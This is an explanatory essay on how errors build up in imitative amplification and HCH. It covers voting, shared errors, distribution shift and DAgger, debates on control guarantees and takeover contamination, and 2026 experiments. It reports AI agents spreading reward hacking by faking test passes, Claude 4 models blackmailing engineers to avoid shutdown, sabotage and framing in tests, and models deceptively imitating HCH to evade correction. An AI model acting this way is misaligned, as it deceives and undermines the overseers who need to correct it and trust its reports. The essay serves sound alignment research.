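Once training has run for d+1 rounds, the bound on e(d) depends on the depth of the question but not on the number of rounds, as long as ε stays the same. Mistakes from earlier rounds don't accumulate, because the human works out every answer afresh.

A model that trains on its own answers without a human lacks this protection. Suppose that each round preserves the old errors and adds new ones at a rate of ε. After n rounds, the error is about nε. Now suppose that a share λ of the training answers is fresh and correct each time:

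e<sub>n+1</sub> = ε + (1 − λ)e<sub>n</sub>.

The error then levels off at ε/λ. With 10% fresh answers it stops at ten times the error of a single round, and with none it keeps growing. This simple model is consistent with research on "model collapse", the decline of models trained repeatedly on their own output. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Cai et al., 2025) reviews that research. Some of the papers it covers suggest that decline is inevitable, while others show that it can be prevented by keeping the original data, mixing real and generated data carefully or checking the generated answers.

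Their own experiments test what happens when the problems also become harder. They first trained a small model on correct answers to easy problems, such as adding numbers of up to 16 digits. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 slightly harder problems, and they trained it on those answers and all the earlier data. Nobody divided the problems or corrected the answers. The method depends on whether the model can solve problems slightly harder than those it has already learned.

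This worked well on some tasks. When the digits were written in reverse order, which makes carrying easier, the model went from 16-digit to 100-digit addition with almost no errors. With digits in the normal order, it started at 10 digits and its performance collapsed within ten rounds. In multiplication, it started with numbers of up to five digits and reached only 13.7% accuracy on six-digit numbers after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues call this failure an "error avalanche", in which wrong answers make the next model worse, and that model then produces more wrong answers.

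Crude filters were often enough to stop it. Wrong answers tended to be too short, so for normal addition the researchers discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. The model then stayed above 98% accuracy for numbers of up to 70 digits.

They also planted errors deliberately after rounds 5 and 20 of reversed addition, then trained for five more rounds. The model tolerated some error before its accuracy crashed, and it tolerated more after round 20. Dropped digits and small changes near the end of a number did more harm than replacing the whole answer with a random number. A plausible reason is that a model can learn a consistent mistake as a rule, but random errors have no pattern to learn. If so, a model trained on the assisted human's answers may be more accurate than those answers when their mistakes are scattered, in which case the recurrence is too pessimistic.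 This would not help when the human or the model makes the same mistake every time.

Individual mistakes also persisted. Lee and colleagues rechecked 19-digit problems that the model had answered wrongly and found that its accuracy on them fell as training continued. The wrong answers were still in the training data, so the model kept relearning them. Imitative amplification avoids this only if developers replace old training answers with new ones. Reusing human answers to save money would let early mistakes remain in the training data.

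### Asking more than once

Engineers make unreliable computers reliable by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. The human in amplification can do the same, by asking each subquestion in three different ways. If the three replies are independent and each is wrong with chance e, at least two of them are wrong with a chance of at most 3e². With three subquestions, the recurrence becomes

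e(d) ≤ ε + 9e(d−1)².

Squaring a small number makes it much smaller, so errors no longer multiply from level to level. If ε is below 1/36, or about 2.8%, the error at every depth stays below

(1 − √(1 − 36ε))/18.

For ε = 0.1% this is 0.101%, compared with 36% at depth 5 without voting. For ε = 1% it is 1.1%. When ε is above the threshold, voting only delays the growth of the bound. With ε = 4%, the bound is 13% at depth 5 and exceeds 100% by depth 8.

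Having the human ask nine questions instead of three adds only a modest amount of work in training, because the model stands in for everything below the top level. In HCH itself, if every person asked nine questions, a tree of depth 5 would have 59,049 people at the bottom instead of 243.

In 2016, Christiano gave the name "reliability amplification" to the problem of using several copies of a system that usually works to build one that fails much less often. He thought that amplification by imitation would need something like this, since otherwise the failure rate would rise with every round. Approval training has some protection against overseer errors. If the overseer goes wrong 1% of the time, an answer's average rating changes by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a very bad answer still scores badly.

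Taking a majority is straightforward only if there is one right answer, and three good security reports, for example, will never match word for word. Christiano gives the example of a system that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies of the system cannot recognise good answers other than their own, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%. He suggests that three copies instead discuss the question, each propose an answer, and then vote for every proposal they approve of.

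This helps to the extent that good copies can recognise good proposals. Suppose one of the three copies is bad, which has a probability of about 3ε. If the group chooses at random, it picks the bad proposal a third of the time, and the failure rate is still ε. If discussion exposes nine out of ten bad proposals, the rate falls to about a tenth of ε. That is a much smaller gain than squaring the rate, but it can be enough to keep the error bounded. With three subquestions, each wrong answer would get through a tenth of the time, so sk would be 0.3 and the error would never exceed 1.43ε.

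Discussion takes time that each copy could have spent on the question. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others may also persuade them, or steer them towards a remaining proposal with a flaw they can't see. For a task with many steps, the copies must also agree on a plan, so that the others can continue if the copy that proposed it fails. Christiano thought redundancy could probably reduce errors faster than amplification multiplied them, without losing too much capability, but he was not certain.

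Voting can work on a very large scale when answers are short and exact. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated each step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

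If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer is first to lead by v votes with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>v</sup>).

At an error rate of 0.1% per vote, a single call per step would produce about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of making no mistakes, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. Each extra vote required allows a task about a thousand times longer. The system used the small model GPT-4.1 mini and completed every move correctly.

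The puzzle is a chain in which each step depends on the one before, so k is 1. The model also did not have to decide how to divide the task. In a preliminary experiment closer to HCH, Meyerson and colleagues had models split each multiplication problem into two smaller problems and a rule for combining the results, down to a depth of 5. They used votes from other calls to choose the splits and the combined results. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

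### Errors that the copies share

Voting fails if the copies make the same mistake. This is a serious concern in amplification because the human consults copies of one trained model, which all share any error that distillation left in its weights. If the model has wrongly learned that a certain router is safe, asking it three times will usually produce the same false answer each time.

Suppose that a share c of the errors is common to all three askings and the rest are independent. The majority is then wrong with a chance of at most ce + 3e². With three subquestions,

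e(d) ≤ ε + 3c·e(d−1) + 9e(d−1)².

The common errors multiply by 3c at each level, as they would without a vote. They stay under control only if 3c is below 1 and ε is below (1 − 3c)²/36.

| Share of errors in common (c) | Largest ε that voting can contain | Bound at depth 5 if ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.44% | 0.25% |
| 30% | 0.03% | 0.50% |
| 50% | None | 2.4% |
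| 100% | None | 36% |

Voting still reduces the error at depth 5 when half of the errors are shared, but the error keeps growing with depth. More votes do not help, since extra copies repeat the shared errors. A human who asks ten subquestions needs c below 10%.

The Hanoi experiment shows that a small test of independence can mislead. In two separate runs on the same 10,000 moves, Meyerson and colleagues found no move that the model got wrong both times. But over the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than the one or two expected by chance. Many of these double errors came from very long or badly formatted replies, in which the model's reasoning had become muddled. Discarding such replies reduced double errors.

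One move took 18 votes to decide. In two of the wrong replies, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and chose the same illegal move. It wrote the resulting position differently each time, so the system counted the replies as separate candidates. If the positions had matched, both votes would have gone to the same wrong answer, bringing it closer to beating the right one.

Training several models separately is a more thorough way to make errors independent. Lee and colleagues trained five multiplication models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit number, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. Voting and the filter for short answers together let training continue to nine-digit numbers with almost perfect accuracy.

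Two details make this less encouraging for amplification. The researchers used the vote as a filter and could discard any problem on which the models disagreed, whereas a human who needs a subanswer has to deal with the disagreement. Also, 6.7% of the answers that passed the filter were still wrong. If the models' errors were independent, four separately trained models would almost never agree on the same wrong answer, because there are so many ways to get a long multiplication wrong.

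Copies can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any task they could not complete. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

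At these rates, a majority vote among three agents can be less reliable than a single agent. If each agent has a 7% chance of cheating and they work independently, the chance that at least two cheat is 1.4%. If they instead work one after another, and each sees the earlier submissions marked as accepted, Vaid's figures imply a chance of about 10%, which is higher than the 7% for one agent.

A reviewer that rejects bad answers gives only partial protection. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the cheats in the record, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

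Simple HCH has no shared record, since each copy sees only its own question and the replies to its own subquestions. Vaid's results are a reason to avoid a shared record in training too, by starting fresh each of the three times the question is asked and not showing earlier replies. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

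The effect also varies widely between models. It appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Developers therefore need to measure the share of common errors on the model they are training, under the conditions in which the human will consult it.

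## Finding errors off the training distribution

The average error over the training questions is a poor guide to the error on any kind of question that was rare in training. Suppose questions about router firmware make up 0.1% of training, and the model gets half of them wrong and everything else right. Its average error is 0.05%. But if every audit of a company's routers needs a firmware answer, half of those audits will go wrong.

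### Coverage

Let p(q) be the frequency of question q in training and u(q) its frequency in use. If C is the largest value of u(q)/p(q) for any question, then

error in use ≤ C × error in training.

The error in use is at most C times the training error, because no question counts for more than C times as much in use as it did in training. If users ask only about firmware, C is 1,000 and the bound is 1,000 × 0.05% = 50%, which is the error they see. If users ask a question that never occurs in training, C is infinite and the training error gives no bound.

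In amplification, the mismatch can recur at every level of the tree. If the subquestions at each level are up to twice as frequent as in training, then with three subquestions per question and a depth of 5, the bound on accumulated error rises from 364 to 9,331 times the copying error.

Christiano and colleagues required the training questions to cover every subquestion that the human asks, as well as the questions that people care about. The human's answer to a large question depends on the model's answers to smaller ones, and the model learns to answer only the questions included in training.

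In their permutation task, for example, everyone at the bottom of HCH's tree for the 63rd power answers a question about the third power. The researchers first picked one of the five depths and then a power at that depth, so the third power made up 10% of training. If they had picked powers from 2 to 63 with equal probability, it would have made up only 1.6%.

In a realistic project, developers would start with the questions that interest them and have to construct the rest of the training questions. They could record the subquestions that the human asks, add them to training, and repeat this with the new subquestions until no new kinds appear. The list may be incomplete, because the human asks different things as the model's replies improve, and users bring tasks that nobody foresaw. Christiano hoped that, for any task, people could keep breaking questions down until the pieces were simple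 enough for a model to learn. He thought it more likely than not that, if amplification works at all, developers could limit the human to such small questions or remove the human entirely.

Adding training questions helps when the training set lacks some kind of subquestion. Two other causes of error need different remedies. The model's own mistakes can produce inputs that nobody would otherwise have written, and a model can match the human throughout training while pursuing some other goal.

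### When the model's mistakes change its inputs

On-policy distillation addresses this problem in language models, but researchers who train robots and self-driving cars encountered it earlier. Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses recordings of an expert to train a model to predict the expert's action in each situation. An expert driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car near the edge. A model that drifts towards the edge has therefore learned little about how to get back.

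Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the model has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step when its situation is like those in the recordings. If it recovers immediately from every mistake, it makes 0.1 mistakes per task on average. If one mistake causes it to get every later step wrong, the average is 4.9. In this worst case, the average number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps, as long as mistakes are still rare.

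In 2011, Stéphane Ross and colleagues introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as behavior cloning with a loop for collecting data:

1. The model attempts the task itself.
2. The expert looks at each situation that the model reached and gives the action they would have taken there.
3. Developers add these examples to the earlier ones and retrain the model on all of them.
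4. The improved model attempts the task again.

According to *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), DAgger reduces the growth of errors from quadratic to linear in the number of steps. The improvement depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) define μ as the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's bound on the total loss is proportional to μ times the number of steps. A car that drifts slightly out of lane loses little, but one that drives off a cliff can lose all the reward for the task, and DAgger's bound is then no better than the traditional one for behavior cloning.

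Amplification already partly resembles DAgger, because the human answers after reading the model's actual replies, including the wrong ones, and the training data therefore include the human's responses to them. A model that stands in for the human lacks this protection unless developers keep updating it. Christiano and colleagues trained their stand-in continuously because the replies it had to respond to changed as the main model improved.

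Wrong replies can also lead to new subquestions. If the model reports a mail server that does not exist, the human may ask how that server is configured. This question would never come up in HCH, and a list of sensible questions about the company would not include it. Developers can find such questions only by having the human work with the current model.

### What later theory says about long tasks

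Foster and colleagues showed that behavior cloning can do much better than the quadratic estimate suggests. They used the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's action. Added up over a task, this measures how likely the model was to produce the expert's whole sequence of actions, rather than counting separate mistakes. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected loss of reward is at most of the order of

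R · log|Π| / n,

where R is the most reward that a task can give, |Π| is the number of policies the model could learn and n is the number of demonstrations. The number of steps does not appear. If a task scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, making it ten times longer need not require any more demonstrations.

They also proved that consulting the expert during training, as DAgger does, cannot improve on this without further assumptions. In experiments, a simulated walking robot learned equally well at every task length, and a model playing an Atari game did slightly better on longer tasks. The results for text generation were less clear.

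The theorem assumes that some learnable policy matches the expert exactly, an assumption that eventually fails in amplification. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) shows that, in this case, the ratio of the trained model's error to that of the best available model grows with the length of the text. A more robust version of next-token prediction keeps the ratio at most roughly proportional to the length, but no objective of that kind can do better.

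The expert in amplification is also unreliable, since the human sometimes receives wrong subanswers. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model this with an expert who takes the right action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise acts from a noise distribution. The aim is to perform as well as the expert would without the noise. In general, learning from recordings alone then takes a number of demonstrations that grows like

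(1 − η)<sup>−H</sup>,

where H is the number of steps. With 5% noise, only 0.6% of 100-step recordings contain no noise at all. Doubling the length to 200 steps multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about 169. If the model can instead ask the noisy expert about situations it reaches itself, doubling the length multiplies the number needed by at most four.

Their experiments agree with the theory. Training on the model's own attempts clearly beat training on recordings when the teacher was noisy, both on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on school mathematics problems. The methods performed about equally well when the teacher was clean.

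These results favour collecting the human's corrections on the model's own attempts. They are less reassuring about wrong subanswers, because the theory assumes that noise affects every step at the same rate, while the consulted model's errors may be concentrated in one kind of question and recur every time.

### Average-case performance and worst-case control

A model that pursues a goal other than the intended one may have no measurable error in training. It might answer every practice question about network security correctly, but conceal a weakness it can exploit when a question could only have come from a real network. Covering more situations in training helps only if they happen to include the ones that change the model's behavior.

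Christiano distinguishes ordinary mistakes from malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful. He wants every model in the sequence to meet two guarantees:

- **Performance:** the model does well on average over the questions it receives.
- **Control:** the model never works against the people overseeing it, on any question, even when it performs badly.

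The plan is to carry both guarantees from one round to the next by induction. Suppose M<sub>n</sub> meets both. A human who consults M<sub>n</sub> should perform better than M<sub>n</sub> alone, and no part of this combined system is working against the overseers. Training M<sub>n+1</sub> to copy the combined system gives good average performance. To also give M<sub>n+1</sub> the control guarantee, the combined system searches for inputs on which M<sub>n+1</sub> would cause harm, and developers train that behavior away. If the search succeeds, M<sub>n+1</sub> meets both guarantees and the next round can begin.

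Wei Dai objected that neither guarantee ensures that the search succeeds. A system that performs well on average could still miss some obscure kind of harmful behavior. The control guarantee means the system will not cause harm itself, but it does not ensure that the system can recognise every harmful tendency in another model. Wei Dai therefore thought the induction needed a third guarantee about detection.

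Christiano replied that average performance is enough for the search itself, because if the combined system usually finds a harmful input when one exists, developers will usually learn about it. Wei Dai answered that a system might succeed at checking every model in its training distribution except the one developers are about to use, and its average performance would still be high.

Christiano's answer was to make checking the current model about half of the system's tasks. A system that failed at the checks would then have a poor average. If its overall error is 5%, its error on the checks can be at most 10%, which is the coverage bound with C = 2. He added that failing a tenth of the checks does not mean the checked model causes harm on a tenth of its inputs, because the other checks can still catch the problem. If the failures were independent, the chance of six checks in a row all missing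 would be one in a million.

Shared errors limit what repeated checks can achieve, as they do with voting. If the model cannot recognise 1% of the possible faults, repeating the check never brings the chance of missing one below 1%. The model must also be able to do the checks. Christiano says that the argument needs some learnable model that does well on most of the subtasks, and that the approach fails if even an amplified overseer cannot certify a model as harmless.

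Wei Dai also pointed out that a check could work for most models during training and still let a few harmful ones through. Christiano suggested freezing a model that seems sound and testing it for much longer. He agreed, though, that the mathematical guarantees he had in mind cover only the questions that come up while training continues. After deployment, the model could perform arbitrarily badly until developers supplied corrective data, and if it had caused a catastrophe, the correction would usually come too late.

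Another critic questioned whether an average and a worst case are enough to describe what people want. Suppose two copies of a model must meet, and each randomly picks one of two equally good places. Each choice looks perfect on its own, and neither is catastrophic, but the copies miss each other half the time. Christiano said the overseer could score a decision by the difference it makes given the rest of the system. He regarded making a model predictable enough to coordinate as a separate problem.

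### Adversarial training and its limits

The search for harmful inputs is a form of adversarial training. An adversary looks for inputs on which the model does something catastrophic, developers train the model to behave well on them, and the adversary tries again. Random testing is a poor substitute. If one input in a billion triggers the harmful behavior, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding one.

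Christiano mainly worries that some failures will remain however hard developers test. He imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2<sup>N</sup> seconds. The 24th then takes about six months and the 34th more than 500 years. With a thousand times as much computing power, developers would find only about ten more failures in the same time, while situations that no adversary had considered would keep arising.

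He suggests looking inside the model to make the adversary's job easier. Training can make a part of a network capable only if that part does something during training. A malign failure requires capable reasoning, so the part of the network that does this reasoning should be active on ordinary training questions, even if it causes harm only on other inputs. An overseer who understood that part could construct the conditions that would trigger the failure.

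Developers could also try verification, which means proving that no input leads to harmful behavior. This requires a precise definition of harm, and nobody can write one down. Amplification might supply a substitute, a slow but trusted model of the overseer that developers could check a faster model against. Debate instead rewards an opponent for exposing a hidden error.

Fixing the failures that testers find can make the remaining ones harder to see, because after many rounds training may have removed only the faults that people could understand. Christiano therefore thought that developers without great confidence in their methods should treat the discovery of a potential catastrophe as a near miss and rethink the project, instead of training the fault away and carrying on.

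### Whether imperfect copies are dangerous

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of Christiano's approach, accepts that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person. He asks how quickly this trustworthiness disappears as the copy becomes less exact. He would worry little about a copy that differed from the person only in being slightly less clever. But if the only guarantee is that a human judge cannot distinguish the copy from the person, the copy could do anything that the judge cannot detect.

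Even if a hostile imitator corrupts only one reply in a million, a huge tree with a billion replies where corruption would do damage will contain about a thousand corrupted ones. Comparing the imitator's predictions with the person's real answers exposes it slowly, because each real answer is only about a millionth less likely under the hostile imitator than under an honest one. It takes about seven million answers to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against the hostile imitator, and Yudkowsky assumed that each answer would take a person a day. Christiano's best guess was that a better statistical method would need only a fixed number of samples for each bad predictor.

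Yudkowsky repeated the argument in the comments on Hubinger's post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021). He wrote that imitations of a trusted person called Bob are "imperfect, and if they scale to do vast amounts of work, kill you". Hubinger agreed that this was a legitimate response to plain imitative amplification. He would not consider a model safe to amplify if developers know only that it behaves like Bob, because it may have some other goal that happens to produce similar behavior.

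Hubinger's own proposal adds the condition that the model's only goal should be to produce the answer HCH would give, regardless of that answer's effects. Such a model could still reason about distant consequences where HCH would, but Hubinger argues that it would have no reason to deceive its developers. Several commenters doubted that such reasoning can be separated from deception so easily, because reasoning well enough to make far-reaching plans may already involve the ability and the motive to deceive.

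Christiano also accepts that imitations will be imperfect and make mistakes everywhere, but he wants training to ensure that none of those mistakes involves working against people. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore mostly about whether developers can use the overseer's checks to control what kind of errors occur when they cannot make errors rare enough.

Imitation could produce the dangerous kind of error by copying human planning too crudely. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a flexible model trained to predict human decisions should learn something close to the planning process behind them, but probably not exactly the same. For instance, a security analyst might plan only to the end of the week, while the model learns the same method of planning without the time limit. The two agree on every training question that a week's work can settle.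 On a question about the next ten years, the model might make plans that the analyst would never consider, such as acquiring resources for later use. Krueger was uncertain how much this matters, because small errors may be harmless and developers might be able to restrict the model to forms that do not plan.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised a problem that better prediction does not solve. An imitator predicts what will appear where a human's answer should be. A hostile AI could take over the world before the human writes the answer and decide what appears there instead, and an accurate predictor assigns this possibility the correct probability. Kosoy expects the contamination to grow in proportion to the takeover risk at the time of deployment and to the amount of human thought that the system imitates. If each imitated day has a one-in-a-million chance of contamination, 10,000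 imitated days give about a 1% chance of at least one contaminated answer.

Kosoy still saw a strong case for imitation, because a reliable, amplified imitation of today's researchers should find any solution they could have found. To make imitation reliable, Kosoy proposed that the AI consult a real person whenever plausible explanations of the past data give different answers. This would also catch many unfamiliar questions, and the person would be needed less and less often. But Kosoy had shown this only in a theoretical model that was not feasible to build.

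### The case that imitation is probably safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced model trained to imitate humans would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. Its basic argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. A model that did both would be easy to tell apart from a human, which should not be true of an advanced imitator.

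They then answer six arguments to the contrary, including Krueger's. They reply that a model has to explain all its training data, and a theory that people plan in a human way in most situations but optimally in a few is needlessly complicated. Even very thorough human work looks nothing like a plan that begins by taking over the world to ensure success, so if the data distinguish the two, the trained model should as well.

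Yudkowsky argued that a model able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan, which could then serve other ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning component inside a predictor only computes a plan, and nothing connects that plan to actions in the world. They also consider a component that imitates people during training to pursue its own goal later. During training, the component is useful only for approving the output of whatever part does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so they expect training to gradually remove the component. They are less confident in this argument because it depends on the design of the network.

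Cohen and Hutter's paper covers models trained to imitate humans, and does not discuss a human who consults the model. Parts of the argument weaken when the target is an amplified human. We know from the historical record what individuals have done, but nobody has observed HCH. Cohen and Hutter also argue that a model imitating a novelist could not write a working plan for taking over the world, because no human novelist could, but a large tree of people might be able to. The further the assisted human's abilities exceed those of one person, the less clearly the target's planning differs from dangerously competent planning.

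The argument about hidden components depends less on who the model imitates, so if it is right, it should mostly apply to amplification too. But the paper's basic argument also assumes that the training examples come from people, whereas in amplification they come partly from earlier models. Kosoy's contamination problem is not among the six arguments that the paper answers.

### Evidence from 2026 on behavior in new situations

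Experiments on language models can test how far good behavior in training carries over to inputs outside the training distribution. Most of these experiments train models to follow principles rather than to copy an assisted human, so they provide only indirect evidence about HCH.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models, acting as agents in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat without tools. They think that in situations this training didn't cover, the models reverted to behavior learned from their original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. Calling the AI in a scenario by a name other than Claude made harmful behavior more common.

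They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, on average, in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with harmless responses | 30 million | 15% |
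| The same kind of dilemmas, with responses that often discuss ethics and values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much less common. In the advice conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the model took no actions, so they resembled the tests much less. Yet training on them matched the best test score with about 1/28 as much text, and gave the best overall result on an older version of the audit.

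The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

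In amplification, a low copying error on familiar questions may be only weak evidence of a low error on unfamiliar ones. Having the human write out the reasons for an answer may help, since demonstrations with reasons worked much better than demonstrations of harmless behavior alone. Nobody has tested whether this holds when the target is an assisted human.

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons for language models on synthetic text that reflected a constitution. The text contained no harmful requests or attempts to bypass safeguards, but the add-ons made models better at resisting such attempts, especially in long conversations. Increasing the add-ons' strength improved this resistance further but also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

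In emergent misalignment, a narrow bad habit spreads into broader misbehavior. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents did not protect models from this when the habit was exploiting flaws in a reward.

Training on principles can also make subtly misaligned answers more common. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b gave subtly misaligned answers to 1.0% of test questions. After reinforcement learning on three versions of a constitution, the rates were 15.0%, 32.5% and 40.5%. None of the models showed egregious misalignment on this test, so a check for blatant failures alone would have missed the change.

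A model that does well on new situations may stop doing so after more training. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that its evaluations are only proxies for real misbehavior, and that it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Imitative amplification changes the model again every round, so developers would need to keep whole kinds of subquestion out of training and, after each round, compare the model's answers to those subquestions with the assisted human's answers.

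## Deciding what safety claim the HCH limit supports

Error estimates indicate how far a model is from HCH. They matter for safety only if HCH is safe and a model close to HCH is safe too. Hubinger and his critics have mostly argued about HCH itself, but a developer who wants to use a trained model needs both conditions to hold.

### Why HCH became the goal

When Christiano defined HCH in 2016, he called it the best way he knew to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment," but said it had plenty of problems.

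HCH gives each copy of the person only an hour or a day, and we know fairly well how people behave over a day. Once someone has chosen the person, the time limit and the instructions, the definition determines the answer to every question of finite depth. What a person would conclude after thinking about a question for 10,000 years would depend on many further choices, such as whom the person talks to and how they stay sane.

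This is useful only if many short efforts add up to a lot of thought. A commenter asked Christiano what a tree with ten levels could achieve if everyone in it had one day and could ask ten questions. The billion or so people in such a tree would do three million years of work between them. Christiano guessed that they might start without calculus and arrive at general relativity, at least if their messages could refer to one another's work. He said most people were less optimistic.

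Christiano also noted that the more guarded the person is, the less HCH can do, but the more likely it is to reflect that person's interests.

Hubinger prefers HCH because people can analyse it. It is a tree of humans, so one can study a single human and then how the humans interact. He thinks perfect play in a debate is much harder to analyse, where superhuman debaters may show the judge any string of characters.

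### Hubinger's argument from the optimum

Hubinger treats outer alignment as a question about the loss: if a model really were trying to optimise it, would we like that model? Inner alignment concerns whether training produces such a model. In 2020 he proposed a way to judge a loss function without knowing how anyone will train on it. A loss L is outer aligned at optimum if

every model M* with L(M*) = min<sub>M</sub> L(M) is trying to do what we want,

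where the minimum covers all possible functions from inputs to outputs. The word "trying" leaves room for honest mistakes. HCH might give the wrong answer to a hard question about router firmware, but Hubinger would still call it aligned if everyone in the tree was trying to help.

His case for imitative amplification has five steps.

| Step | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. The loss has a known optimum. | The limit |
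| 2. The optimum is HCH. | The limit |
| 3. HCH is trying to do what we want. | The limit |
| 4. The loss is therefore outer aligned at optimum. | The limit |
| 5. Pressing harder on the loss therefore does not in itself lead away from safety. | Trained models |

The first two steps depend on the conditions for convergence, such as finite depth and a fixed policy. Hubinger adds that developers must keep enlarging the training data, and he leaves the problems of finite data to inner alignment.

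No training run reaches the optimum, but Hubinger argues that alignment there still matters because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for the measure. For example, the measure and the goal may diverge at extreme values, or raising the measure may do nothing for the goal. Hubinger argues that alignment at the optimum almost rules out both problems.

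He accepts that two other failures can still occur before training reaches the optimum. A model may learn to pursue something that merely correlates with HCH's answers, or it may deliberately copy HCH to get through training. Suppose training produces three models in succession. The first makes obvious mistakes, the second copies HCH almost perfectly to avoid correction, and the third is HCH. The loss falls each time, but the second model is the most dangerous. Step 5 therefore removes one reason to fear further training, but it doesn't show that every reduction in loss makes a model safer.

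Hubinger also had a practical reason for studying the loss separately. He expects a good loss function to outlast the networks that people train on it. Researchers soon replaced plain convolutional networks with better designs, for example, but they still train the new networks to classify images.

### Side effects outside the loss

A commenter called Ofer argued that no loss function is outer aligned at optimum by this definition. His argument was that any model with a perfect loss could be changed so that it hacks the computer's operating system before answering. Its answers would be the same, so its loss would still be perfect, but it would no longer be trying to do what we want. Ofer later allowed an exception for losses that depend on something besides the model's output.

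Yudkowsky gives a similar example in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). It is easy to check that a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. He thought exact imitation of a human would avoid this problem, because the outputs would have only the properties of the human's outputs. This is true of the answers, but Ofer's objection is about what the machine does while producing them.

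Hubinger replied that he would count every channel between the model and the world as part of its input or output. The altered model then has different outputs from HCH, so it is not an optimum. He would also treat any way of hacking the loss as part of the loss's specification.

The reply fixes the definition but makes step 2 harder to satisfy. A loss that compares only written answers does not measure anything the model does through other channels. The developers would have to close those channels, for example by isolating the computer, or include them in the loss. Ofer also mentioned "mind crimes", meaning computations that create suffering minds. These need not affect any output, so including more channels in the loss does not rule them out.

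### Safety at a stated level of ability

Wei Dai pointed out that HCH is trivially safe if its instructions tell everyone to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Calling HCH aligned is therefore meaningless without also specifying what it can do.

Hubinger called this a good point. He was thinking of actual people with careful instructions, and he thought the resulting HCH was more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. He preferred to make claims about HCH for a specific human, because nobody knows what strange arrangements might be needed to reach a given level of ability.

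The safety claim should specify both the human and the instructions. "HCH is safe" could become "HCH, with this security analyst and these instructions, can audit a company's network and is trying to do so honestly." Someone could then test whether the instructions that make the analyst safe also prevent a useful audit.

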